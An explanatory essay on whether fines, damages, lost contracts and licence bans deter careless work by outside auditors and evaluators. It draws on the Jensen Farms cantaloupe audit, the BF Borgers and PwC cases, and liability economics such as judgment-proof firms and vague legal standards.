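# Whether fines and lawsuits deter low-quality work by contracted evaluators and auditors

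## What contracted evaluators do and how they can be penalised

Contracted evaluators are outside firms that companies and governments pay to audit, inspect, certify or test something that another party is responsible for. Accountants who audit a company's books are the best-known example. Others rate food factories, test car exhausts or search a bank's old transactions for breaches of sanctions. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, finds large accounting firms, small specialist companies and publicly accredited bodies offering the same kind of service for artificial intelligence. Investors, shoppers and regulators rely on evaluators because they cannot check the accounts or the factory themselves. Whether fines, lawsuits and lost business make evaluators more careful depends partly on how much of their work others can see.

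On July 25, 2011, an auditor spent about four hours at the packing house of Jensen Farms, a family cantaloupe grower in Colorado, and gave it a score of 96%, a "superior" rating. Listeria bacteria on melons from that packing house infected 146 people in 28 states, and 30 of them died, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). The farm's large retail customers required the audit. The farm hired Primus Labs from a retailer's list of about ten acceptable auditors, and Primus Labs subcontracted the job to Bio Food Safety. If the farm had failed the audit, it could have lost its customers.

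Nothing in the committee's account suggests that the farm's owners, the Jensen brothers, wanted a lax audit. They asked the previous year's auditor how to improve their process and, by their account, he advised them to consider replacing a cooler that recirculated its water, though he told committee staff he did not remember whether he had given advice. They bought second-hand equipment that had processed potatoes, and they stopped putting chlorine in the wash water. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later named both changes as probable causes of the contamination.

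### Why careless work is hard to see

Before the outbreak, a retailer could not have told this audit from a careful one, because both would have produced a score, a rating and a list of faults. This one recorded three "major deficiencies", including a lack of hot water for hand washing, and three minor ones. The farm had packed cantaloupes for twenty years without a reported food safety problem. Primus Labs passed 98.7% of the facilities it audited in 2010, which could equally mean that the facilities were clean or that the auditors missed most of the problems.

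Bad outcomes do reveal some failures. According to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), Democrats on the committee pointed out that a peanut processor and an egg producer had also received high ratings shortly before outbreaks in 2009 and 2010. These cases came to notice because people fell ill, so they don't show how many plants with equally poor audits never hurt anyone, or hurt people whose illness nobody traced.

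Financial audits have the same problem. Ehrmann and Prinz (2023), in *The auditing game*, compiled 84 large accounting scandals and found that regulators had exposed about half of them, and investors, whistleblowers and the media together about a quarter. Auditors had reported only around 11%. These figures slightly understate how much fraud auditors catch, since a fraud that an auditor stops early never becomes a scandal. Even so, the public usually learns of a missed fraud from someone other than the auditor, and often late. Langenbucher notes that for many kinds of evaluator, the market cannot reliably observe failure even after the event.

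### Four kinds of poor work

Sometimes the evaluator does not do the tests. In May 2024 the SEC (2024), the American securities regulator, charged the audit firm BF Borgers with widespread failures in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 company filings. Staff had copied the previous period's working papers and changed the dates, according to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. One employee had also entered electronic approvals in the names of a partner, a reviewer and a staff auditor, all within seconds, according to Debevoise's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024). An investor could not have seen any of this in the finished accounts, but the timestamps were strong evidence for an investigator with the files.

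It is harder to prove that a test was done badly. The Jensen Farms auditor gave the design and condition of the equipment 10 out of 10. KALW (2012) reported that FDA investigators who came in September found parts of the washing and drying machinery that "appeared to be uncleanable", with visible dirt on some areas even after cleaning. The contrast counts heavily against the auditor, but the investigators knew they were looking for the source of an outbreak, and they saw the machines taken apart. Anyone who calls the original score careless has to establish what a competent auditor would have noticed in four hours.

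An evaluator can also do the tests and then soften the findings. In 2007 the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired a consulting unit of PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms, to review payments involving sanctioned countries such as Iran and Sudan, for a report to regulators. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report*, in the eleventh month of the twelve-month job PwC found that the bank had issued special instructions on "wire stripping", which means removing details from payment messages that would expose a sanctioned party. Orrick's *New York Announces Latest Action Against A Bank Consulting Firm* (2014) says New York's Department of Financial Services alleged that PwC cut warning language and the English translation of those instructions from its report at the bank's request. Business Standard reported that PwC also presented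 as its own conclusion a reassurance about the completeness of the data that it had originally attributed to the bank. PwC maintained that its report "disclosed the relevant facts". A regulator can prove this kind of softening only by obtaining the drafts.

The remaining kind of poor work is an audit whose scope is too narrow to find the fault. The Jensen Farms auditor noted on the front page of his report that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution such as chlorine, but he took off no points. Under Primus Labs policy, auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued guidance but no specific regulations for cantaloupe processing. The subcontractor's president told committee staff that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law". *Food Safety Problems Slip By Private Auditors* (The Tech, 2009) reports that the auditor who inspected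 a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia in 2008 did not have to test for salmonella. He rated the plant "superior", and investigators later found that it had been shipping contaminated peanuts and paste for at least nine months. This kind of poor work is the hardest to punish, because an auditor who faithfully follows a narrow checklist may not have broken any promise.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

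In a client-pays arrangement, the party under evaluation chooses the evaluator and pays its fee. The Peanut Corporation paid for an audit meant to reassure Kellogg and other buyers. The bank selected and paid PwC (Posner, 2014) for a review that would help regulators set the bank's fine. In both cases, the people who most needed an accurate answer did not hire or pay the evaluator.

Nestlé, by contrast, inspected the peanut company's plants itself in 2002 and 2006 and both times declined to buy, according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*. These inspections took place years before the "superior" rating, so the results are not directly comparable. But Nestlé was inspecting for its own purposes and had no reason to want the plants to pass. Thorough inspections are also more expensive. An FDA inspection costs some $8,000, while the cheapest private audits cost about $1,000.

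When clients pay their own evaluators, they can choose one they expect to give a favourable report, a practice called audit shopping. The clearest evidence comes from vehicle emissions testing, where leniency is illegal but drivers want it and can switch stations to get it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities and found that stations with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whom they failed.

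Audits of company accounts are a less clear-cut case. Ehrmann and Prinz cite earlier research in which a critical audit report made a client more likely to change auditor. They also argue that the individual partner's incentives can differ from the firm's. One client provides a small share of a large audit firm's revenue but may be the local partner's entire business, and a thorough audit risks turning up something that ends the relationship. A shallow audit is then safer for the partner even when it is bad for the firm. The argument rests on a game-theoretic model and the history of known scandals. Ehrmann and Prinz concede that it is difficult to test directly, because nobody writes down an understanding to keep an audit shallow. There is no evidence that Jensen Farms shopped for a lenient auditor, and it had no need to, because the auditor it hired rarely failed anyone.

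### Fines, damages, lost contracts and lost licences

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What they must show | When it arrives | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine | An agency with power over the evaluator | A breach of law or professional standards, unless the firm settles | Months to years after the work | The firm, and sometimes a named individual |
| Damages | A court, or the parties by settlement | A duty to the injured person, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused | Usually years after the harm | Often an insurer first, then the firm |
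| Lost contract | The client, or a buyer who relies on the report | Nothing | At once, or at renewal | The firm, and the partner who held the account |
| Lost licence | A regulator or professional body | Misconduct grave enough to justify exclusion, unless the firm settles | When the order takes effect | The firm, named individuals, or both |

The audit firm BF Borgers agreed to pay a $12 million fine and its owner a $2 million fine, and both accepted an immediate and permanent suspension from practising before the SEC, according to Compliance Week's *‘Sham audit mill’*. The charges included improper professional conduct and violations of antifraud and recordkeeping rules, according to CFO Dive. The penalties came less than a year after the last of the audits in question.

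PwC's penalty took far longer, coming in 2014, more than six years after PwC had finished the work by its own reckoning. Fox Business' *PriceWaterhouseCoopers to pay $25M, suspended 2 years from new bank consulting* describes the terms as a $25 million payment and a two-year suspension from consulting for new bank clients. The regulator apparently found no violation of law, so a firm may pay without anyone proving a breach. DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014) reported that the bank paid a further $315 million for pressuring its consultant, more than twelve times what the consultant paid for giving in. Delay matters because a firm deciding how hard to work has reason to discount a penalty that is years away, as well as one that may never come.

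Fines and licence losses also require a regulator. The FDA did not regulate domestic food auditors in 2011, so it had no auditing licence to withdraw from Primus Labs or its subcontractor.

Someone other than the careless party often pays the damages. Professional liability insurance covers the cost of defending a claim that a firm's negligent work caused a loss, and pays the settlement or award up to a limit. The firm pays the deductible and anything above the limit, and may face a higher premium. These policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, and many exclude government fines, so a firm is more likely to pay a fine from its own money than damages. Ehrmann and Prinz add that in accounting, clients usually reimburse litigation costs. Most large audit firms have also given up the form of partnership that made each partner liable for the others' negligence.

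Losing a contract is the quickest penalty and the only one that requires no proof. When the client pays the evaluator, it can also penalise strictness. The emissions stations lost customers for failing cars, and an auditor who had failed Jensen Farms might have lost its business. Only a buyer, insurer or regulator with its own reason to want accurate reports will take business away from an evaluator for being too lenient.

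### The duty of care

A person who sues for negligence must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming them. A client can usually point to its contract, but the people hurt by a bad evaluation often have no contract with the evaluator. The people who ate the cantaloupes, for example, had not hired Primus Labs. Jensen Farms went bankrupt, so victims had good reason to sue the other companies involved.

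American courts once generally required "privity", a direct contract between the two sides of a lawsuit. The standard authority for auditors is *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York decision in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single mistake could leave accountants owing unlimited sums to an unlimited number of strangers. Courts have since made exceptions. The one that mattered for the cantaloupe victims is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. It applies when a firm performs a service for a client and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect other people. If the firm fails to take reasonable care, it can be liable to those people for physical harm, provided one of three conditions also holds: the carelessness increased the risk, the firm had taken over a duty that its client owed to those people, or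 someone relied on the work and harm followed. Because the section covers physical harm, it does little for investors who have only lost money.

In *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana applied this rule to a daughter's claim over her father's death. Primus Labs argued that it had owed him no duty, that she had described no breach, and that nothing connected the audit to his illness. The judge rejected all three arguments and let the case proceed. As courts must at that stage, he assumed her allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the audit was careless.

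Other judges disagreed. A federal court in Wyoming found that the auditor owed no duty, without mentioning section 324A, and a Louisiana court also dismissed a claim against the auditor, according to FoodNavigator's *Food safety audit firms may be held liable for consumer injuries* (2014). An Oklahoma court ruled for the auditor in December 2013, according to *Underwood v. Jensen Farms* from Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, but the Indiana order cites a March 2014 ruling in the same case as going against the auditor.

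*FSMA and Auditor Liability* (Carvajal, 2014) sets out the reasoning on each side. One court held that Primus Labs had given its report only to the farm, that the victims had not relied on it, and that no contract or regulation had required the farm to be audited. The last point is hard to reconcile with the House committee's finding that the farm's retail customers insisted on an audit. Another court reasoned that a negligent audit foreseeably lets contaminated food reach the shops, since a farm that fails will not ship. This argument is persuasive about the score but less so about the report's contents, because any buyer who read the front page could have learned that the wash water contained no disinfectant, and executives at the farm's distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

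The farm did have a contract with Primus Labs, and its owners agreed to transfer their own claim against the auditor to the victims, the National Agricultural Law Center (2013) reported. No jury decided whether the auditor had been negligent. Sixty-six families' suits ended in a confidential settlement after three and a half years, according to *Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak Settled* by Bill Marler, the victims' lawyer.

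### Specific and general deterrence

A penalty can change the later conduct of the firm that pays it, which is called specific deterrence. It can also change the conduct of unpenalised firms that see the case or fear a similar one, which is called general deterrence. A penalty might have one effect without the other, and showing each takes different evidence.

To show specific deterrence, a researcher needs to measure the quality of a penalised firm's work before and after the penalty, and do the same for similar firms that weren't penalised. The comparison is needed because regulators tend to catch firms in unusually bad years, so the next year's work would probably have been better even without a penalty. BF Borgers was permanently suspended, which stopped its bad audits but left no later work to measure, so nobody will learn whether a fine alone would have improved it.

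Testing for general deterrence requires a difference in the threat itself, such as a law that exposes evaluators to lawsuits in one state but not in its neighbour, and a measure of quality at firms that were never sued. The split rulings in the cantaloupe cases are poorly suited to such a test because they were preliminary and a large auditor like Primus Labs works in many states at once. The settlement was also confidential, so competitors could not tell how much a careless audit might cost them.

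Researchers studying either question also need a measure of quality that does not depend on scandals, because fewer failures come to light both when evaluators take more care and when fewer people check. The most direct method is a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the evaluator's work, as researchers arranged for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For company accounts, researchers more often count restatements, which are a company's corrections to figures it has already published, but this method misses careless audits of accounts that happened to be right.

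## The case that penalties deter careless work

People who expect penalties to improve evaluators' work usually assume that a firm cuts corners when doing so is profitable. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) makes the same assumption about all lawbreaking, from robbery to tax evasion. In his model, a person commits an offence if he expects to end up better off than he would by spending his time and money on something else. Offenders have ordinary motives but differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose. A government can therefore reduce offences without making anyone more honest, by raising the chance of conviction or the size of the punishment.

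A larger punishment can make up for a smaller chance of conviction. Someone who is indifferent to risk treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million like a 2% chance of losing $1 million. The larger, rarer fine is also cheaper to enforce, because catching more offenders takes more investigators and courts, while a fine costs society little beyond collection. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that fines should be enormous and very rarely imposed.

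Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that certainty of conviction deters more than severity of punishment. In his model, this holds only for offenders who like risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a bigger fine than to a higher chance of conviction. Audit firm partners plausibly dislike risk, since they may have much of their wealth in the firm. Large, rare fines could then be a good way to deter them, if they could pay.

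### Why penalise the evaluator as well as its client

An evaluator is rarely the main wrongdoer. When a company falsifies its accounts, its managers plan the fraud and take most of the gains, while the auditor usually just fails to stop it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should also penalise such a bystander. He defined "gatekeeper liability" as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. An auditor can do this by refusing to sign, which is most effective when the client cannot do business without a signature.

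A gatekeeper may also be easier to deter than its client. Langenbucher explains that gatekeepers usually have less to gain from misconduct than their clients, and more to lose. The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi stood to gain a smaller fine from a regulator, while PwC stood to gain its fee and perhaps more work. A penalty too small to deter the bank might therefore still have deterred PwC.

Legal scholars who want gatekeepers to face lawsuits disagree about what a claimant should have to prove. Under a negligence rule, an evaluator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm caused by a wrong report, however careful it was. Langenbucher counts the law professor Frank Partnoy among the supporters of a modified strict liability, with changes such as a cap on the amount. Supporters cite the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial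 crisis as a sign that negligence rules are too weak. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding what a competent auditor would have noticed, which was the hard question about the Jensen Farms audit.

The position of John Coffee, another law professor, is less clear. Langenbucher cites him for the view that negligence should remain the standard, supplemented by better governance and public oversight, but she also notes that he criticised the strict-liability proposals while offering a modified version of his own. American securities law comes close to strict liability for underwriters, the banks that sell a company's new shares, but neither American nor German law has gone that far for auditors whom investors sue.

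Strict liability also has to leave the client with a reason to be careful. The accuracy of a company's accounts depends on its manager's care as well as the auditor's, and if the auditor bears the whole loss, the manager can be less careful. Feess and Nell (1998) solve this problem in a theoretical model, but only by combining strict liability for the auditor, audit fees that vary with the outcome, and fairly priced insurance.

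In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira apply the case for liability to the outside experts companies hire to help them comply with the law. Public enforcers treat corporate wrongdoers more leniently for relying on such experts. Eckstein and Shapira would allow this leniency only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to work more openly. They also want courts to rethink *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that can stop a client from suing its adviser because the client shared in the wrongdoing. Finally, they propose letting shareholders see documents about the experts' work. This may be the most useful of these changes, because the threat of liability has little effect while careless work stays hidden.

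### How large a penalty has to be

Whether a penalty deters a firm depends on how much the firm gains from careless work and on how likely it is to pay, how soon, and how much. In simplified form, a firm that is indifferent to risk works carefully if:

savings from skimping + business gained by leniency < added chance of a penalty × discount for delay × the smaller of the penalty and the firm's assets

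The added chance is the difference between a careless firm's chance of a penalty and a careful firm's. If courts blamed the auditor after every outbreak, regardless of its work, the added chance would be small, and auditors would pay often but gain little by taking care. The firm's assets matter because nobody can collect more than the firm has.

In an invented example, a firm can save $150,000 on a job by skipping tests, and its leniency brings in another $100,000 of business. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a penalty by 2 percentage points. The firm would pay the penalty after five years, and it discounts future money at 10% a year. Each dollar of the penalty is therefore worth about 62 cents today, or about 1.24 cents after multiplying by the 2% added risk. The penalty must be about $20.1 million to outweigh the $250,000 gain. If the firm has only $5 million in assets, its expected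 penalty is at most about $62,000 in today's money, a quarter of what it gains, no matter how much a court awards.

If someone re-checks the firm's work, which raises the added chance to 20%, and the penalty follows at once, $1.25 million is enough. The table uses the same invented figures to separate the effects of detection and delay.

| Added chance of a penalty | Delay | Penalty needed to deter | Highest expected penalty for a firm with $5 million |
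|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Five years | $20.1 million | $62,000 |
| 2% | None | $12.5 million | $100,000 |
| 20% | Five years | $2.0 million | $621,000 |
| 20% | None | $1.25 million | $1 million |

Detection matters much more than delay here. If the penalty came at once but the added chance of detection stayed at 2%, the firm with $5 million would still skimp. Even with a five-year wait, any added chance above about 8% would deter it. Removing the business gained by leniency would help less, because the required penalty would fall only to about $12.1 million, still more than the firm has.

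Even at 2%, the threat of a large penalty would stop the $5 million firm from taking a shortcut that gained it only $50,000. Weak penalties therefore fail to deter the most profitable shortcuts, which in an audit may well mean skipping the tests that take the most staff time.

The example also limits the argument for rare and enormous fines. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that other writers had conflated failing to catch the party that caused the harm with catching a party that cannot pay. A bigger fine can compensate for a low chance of being caught, but not for an inability to pay, so raising the fine from $5 million to $50 million would not change the smaller firm's decision.

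### Evaluators with more to lose

When clients stop trusting a firm, it loses business, which may cost it more than any fine. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), a case about the audit of Continental Illinois Bank, Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that two years of audit fees could not approach what the firm would lose if people believed it would help hide a client's fraud, so it would have been irrational for any of the partners to join in. His reasoning is more convincing about deliberate fraud than about careless work. A partner who skips a few tests probably expects that nothing will go wrong, and may not think he is risking the firm's reputation.

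Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, cites the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981) for the view that reputation is what mainly motivates auditors who face no legal liability. On this reasoning, an auditor with a better reputation has more to lose. An auditor with more clients does too, because a firm that indulges one of its 200 clients puts the other 199 at risk. Rothenberg also reports that ChuoAoyama, PwC's affiliate in Japan, where auditors faced virtually no legal liability, lost a quarter of its clients after an audit failure at the company Kanebo. Although most clients stayed, the departures suggest that clients can punish an auditor without the courts.

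The deep-pockets argument similarly holds that an auditor with more money for a court to take should be more careful. Dye (1993), in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, modelled the audit fee as payment for both the information in the audit and a claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to have been substandard. On this view, a rich auditor can charge more partly because a lawsuit could recover more from it.

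Owners can, however, move their wealth out of the courts' reach. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicted that once auditors could incorporate, the wealthiest would do so and take wealth out of their firms. Large audit firms' move away from full partnership liability fits the prediction about incorporation. An investor therefore cannot judge from a firm's size or fee income how much a court could collect from it.

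In Rothenberg's model, adding a small legal penalty to the threat of a damaged reputation can make audits worse. An auditor worried about its reputation may do more work than professional standards require. Clients expect this extra effort and give no credit for it, so the auditor would be better off if it could commit to doing less. If the law then introduces low damages for substandard work, the auditor's cheapest option is to deliberately fall short of the standard and risk paying them, which leaves audit quality lower than it would have been without damages. This result is theoretical, and Rothenberg also cites a 1999 study by Lennox in which legal liability gave larger audit firms stronger incentives than reputation did.

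### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets and too little insurance to pay what a court could award. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard account of how this affects incentives. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. He will take too little care, and he may take up risky activities that he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm they caused. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

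Evaluators are prone to the same problem because the harm a bad report can do does not depend on the fee or the size of the firm. For example, a food plant that passes a cheap audit may ship to every state.

In the 1986 model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a person who is indifferent to risk and whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead. He takes less care the poorer he is, and none if his assets are low enough.

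Firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause have more reason to take care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only slightly lowers its chance of being liable. Some of these firms will therefore take full care under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds the opposite ranking if care costs money, where Shavell had assumed that it required only effort.

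An evaluator's care consists mostly of paid staff time, so the reply's assumption fits evaluators better. The difference may still be small in practice. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that care is effectively cheaper for a firm facing bankruptcy because a court can't take money the firm has already spent on care. He adds that this matters less when harm is unlikely.

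### Minimum capital and compulsory insurance

A government can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they are allowed to work. This keeps out the firms with the least to lose, but it also keeps out some that ought to be working. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily pay the $100,000 and might run the plant safely. For this reason, the best asset requirement in his 2005 model is always below the full harm. Among evaluators, such a rule would most affect small specialist firms, including good ones.

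Compulsory insurance covers damages that a firm with few assets could not pay itself. It has to be compulsory because such firms have little reason to insure voluntarily. If a firm with $30,000 in assets insured itself against a $100,000 loss, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise have left to its victims.

Insurance strengthens the incentive to take care if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. In Shavell's figures, a person with $100,000 and no insurance gains $100 by cutting his risk of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. If he has $500,000 of cover from an insurer that notices the improvement, his premium falls by $500.

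In the invented example, suppose that the $20.1 million is an award of damages and the firm is fully insured against it. An insurer that knew the firm was skipping tests, and discounted at the same rate, would charge about $250,000 extra, which is all the firm gains by skipping them. The firm has to pay this premium now and can afford to, although it could never pay the award itself.

Liability insurance weakens a firm's incentive to be careful if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is. A person with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 liability and has $80,000 of coverage risks only $20,000 of his own money. Even if the liability is large enough to bankrupt him despite the insurance, paying a $30,000 premium reduces what he can lose from $200,000 to $170,000. In Shavell's 1986 model, people who must buy full coverage from an insurer that cannot observe their care take none. A deductible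 or a coverage limit preserves some of the incentive by leaving part of the loss with the firm.

Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check that a customer has installed a safety device than to check behaviour, such as how well the customer trains its staff. Evaluators' care is almost entirely behaviour. An insurer could have found BF Borgers's faked work by sampling its files, but it would have had to send someone else to Jensen Farms to learn whether the auditor had looked properly inside the washing machinery. Insurers can therefore discourage skipped tests more easily than poor judgement, unless they pay for back-checks. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best insurance requirement does more good than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but either may do more good when they cannot.

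### Personal liability for the partner who signs

Shavell also considers extending liability to parties connected with the firm who have their own assets and some control over its conduct, such as shareholders or a parent company. By the same logic, a government could make the partner who signs an audit report personally liable for it. Liability would then reach some of the personal wealth that incorporation shields, and the penalty would fall on the person who decides how many hours the audit takes. If only the firm pays, the partner's colleagues share the cost of a shallow audit that helped him keep his client.

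Partners also have limited wealth and can insure it, so personal liability has the same judgment-proof problem as firm liability. For people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, Shavell suggests criminal penalties, notably prison, though he adds that these are costly for society to impose. Professional bans, like the one on BF Borgers's owner, are cheaper. A ban takes away the fees a partner would have earned from later audits, so it can deter someone with few assets for a court to seize.

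## The case that penalties fail or do harm

A firm that faces a bigger penalty can lower its risk without working more carefully. It can keep fuller records of the same work, turn away difficult clients or give harsher reports. If the penalty is small, it can pay it. Sceptics argue that these responses are often cheaper than taking care. Most of their arguments assume, as Becker's did, that a firm rationally weighs its gains against its losses.

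### Vague standards

The law requires "reasonable" care, and a court decides afterwards what that meant. This complicates the case for deterrence, which is simplest when work is either careful or careless. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that a vague standard can make a firm take too much care or too little, even if it is indifferent to risk.

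In their model, x measures how far a firm cuts corners, B(x) is what it gains by doing so, and L(x) is the harm it can expect to cause other people. F(x) is the chance that a court will decide it went too far. The firm maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x), while the best level for society, x*, maximises B(x) − L(x). Starting from x*, the firm's gain from cutting slightly more corners is:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

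The first term, the extra harm multiplied by the chance that the firm won't have to pay for it, encourages carelessness. The second term, the rise in the chance of liability multiplied by the whole harm, encourages excessive care because a little more work might let the firm avoid paying anything.

In the invented example below, an audit firm pays $200 for each hour of staff time, and 100 hours of work is best for society. Under strict courts, the firm's chance of having to pay for the harm is 80% if it works 80 hours, 50% if it works 100 and 20% if it works 120. Under lenient courts, few claims succeed and extra work makes little difference, so the chances for the same hours are 10%, 8% and 6%.

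| Hours worked | Staff cost | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost, strict courts | Firm's cost, lenient courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $16,000 | $26,000 | $42,000 | $36,800 | $18,600 |
| 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $21,600 |
| 120 | $24,000 | $17,000 | $41,000 | $27,400 | $25,020 |

The firm works 120 hours under strict courts and 80 under lenient ones. Halving the damages under strict courts, or multiplying them by five under lenient ones, would bring it to the best level of care, 100 hours. The traditional advice is to divide the damages by the chance of punishment. Under lenient courts that chance is 8% at the best level of care, so damages would rise 12.5 times and the firm would work 120 hours, 20 too many. Calfee and Craswell conclude that the traditional advice is right only in special cases, and that the best multiplier can be less than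 one.

Supporters of deterrence can reply that, under the same model, a court could correct the distortion by adjusting the damages or the standard itself. But the court would need to know how the chance of liability changes with each extra hour of work, and Calfee and Craswell acknowledge the administrative difficulties. The distortion may also be small. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, credit the result to a later article, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), but describe the change in a firm's effort as slight. They think the increased risk of a regulator's disapproval hurts firms more, which helps explain why large companies will accept a less favourable rule if it is clear.

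Clearer standards are the simpler remedy. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that lower uncertainty tends to make firms take more compliant positions. But a clear standard for evaluators can also be narrow. The Jensen Farms auditor had a clear rule about when to deduct points, and under it he deducted none for wash water without disinfectant.

### Records instead of searching

Evaluators have to look for faults and record what they did. After a failure, a court or regulator mostly sees the records, so it can check whether an auditor completed a form but will struggle to tell how hard the auditor looked. In *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability* (2005), the law professor Adam Pritchard notes that how hard an audit team works matters a great deal to the quality of the audit and is largely invisible from outside.

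Economists call this a multiple-task problem and usually cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 analysis. When a person divides limited time between two tasks and only one is rewarded or punished, strengthening that incentive can draw time away from the other task. Suppose a food auditor has one hour left. Spending it on photographs and signed forms would cut his firm's chance of losing a lawsuit by 4 percentage points. Taking apart a food-washing machine would cut it by only 1 point, although he would be far more likely to find contamination. The paperwork is therefore worth $3,000 more to the firm than the search if a lawsuit would cost it $100,000, and $300,000 more if the lawsuit would cost $10 million.

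The example depends on the auditor having only one hour. If the firm can add hours, a $10 million liability makes both tasks worth doing. The problem should therefore be worst where the fee pays for little extra time, as in a $1,000 food audit, and milder in an audit of a large company's accounts.

Pritchard quotes a similar complaint from William McDonough, then chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms. McDonough said that fear of lawsuits might lead some auditors to protect themselves by "doing work that all of us might think objectively is excessive". This is weak evidence, because critics were blaming McDonough's own agency for the rising cost of audits. In a sample of 97 public companies, average audit fees had risen from $3.5 million to $5.8 million, and the researchers attributed most of the increase to a new legal requirement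 that auditors assess their clients' internal controls. Doing excessive work is also a different fault from failing to look for errors, and McDonough did not suggest that auditors were finding fewer of them.

The best reply from supporters of penalties is to penalise inaccurate results instead of thin documentation. If a second inspector takes apart a sample of the machines an auditor checked, paperwork won't protect an auditor who missed dirt inside them. The second inspection has to be unannounced and cover the parts of the job that are hard to document, or the auditor will concentrate on whatever the second inspector usually checks.

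### Turning clients away

Even a careful evaluator will lose some lawsuits, because it will miss some well-hidden faults and courts will sometimes blame it wrongly. It has to recover this cost in its fees. Suppose a careful auditor of a risky young company has a 2% chance of owing $10 million. It must charge an extra $200,000 to break even, and if the company can't afford that, the auditor will refuse the work. An auditor with only $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so it needs to add only $20,000. Heavy liability could therefore send the riskiest clients to the evaluators with the fewest assets.

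Evaluators can prevent misconduct by refusing clients, as Kraakman's gatekeepers do, and a dishonest company that can't find an auditor will have trouble raising money. Refusals do harm when evaluators turn away honest clients whose business is new or complicated, or who can't pay the higher fee.

The clearest case of refusal involves credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to default. In July 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had shielded the agencies from liability as "experts" when a company quoted their ratings in the documents for a new sale of securities. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) reports that the agencies refused to let companies include the ratings. The market for asset-backed securities, which are investments backed by pools of loans, froze. The SEC then suspended the change for those securities,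 but not for corporate bonds.

The agencies had unusual bargaining power. Three of them controlled 97% of the regulated American rating industry, and sellers of asset-backed securities could not easily do without them. A small food auditor that refused to work under a new liability rule, by contrast, would probably lose its customers to a competitor.

The journalist Neil Hodge reported similar fears about auditors in Compliance Week after the British regulator imposed record fines. He suggested that some audit firms might avoid large companies because of the risk, which would reduce competition. That is a prediction, and it applies more to large clients, which can usually afford a higher fee, than to small and risky ones.

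A cap on damages would reduce the surcharge for risky clients. In the example, a $2 million cap would cut it from $200,000 to $40,000. The cap would also weaken the large auditor's reason to be careful, so a legislature would have to set it above what a firm can save by skimping. A rule that reliably cleared careful auditors of liability would be better, since it would reduce the surcharge without weakening that reason.

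### Fines as prices

A fine may also weaken someone's sense of obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of fines for parents who collect their children late from day care, gave this argument its name. A parent may hurry because it is unfair to keep a teacher waiting. Once the day-care centre charges for lateness, the same parent may see the extra time as a service worth the money. A small fine can then prevent less lateness than the guilt it replaced.

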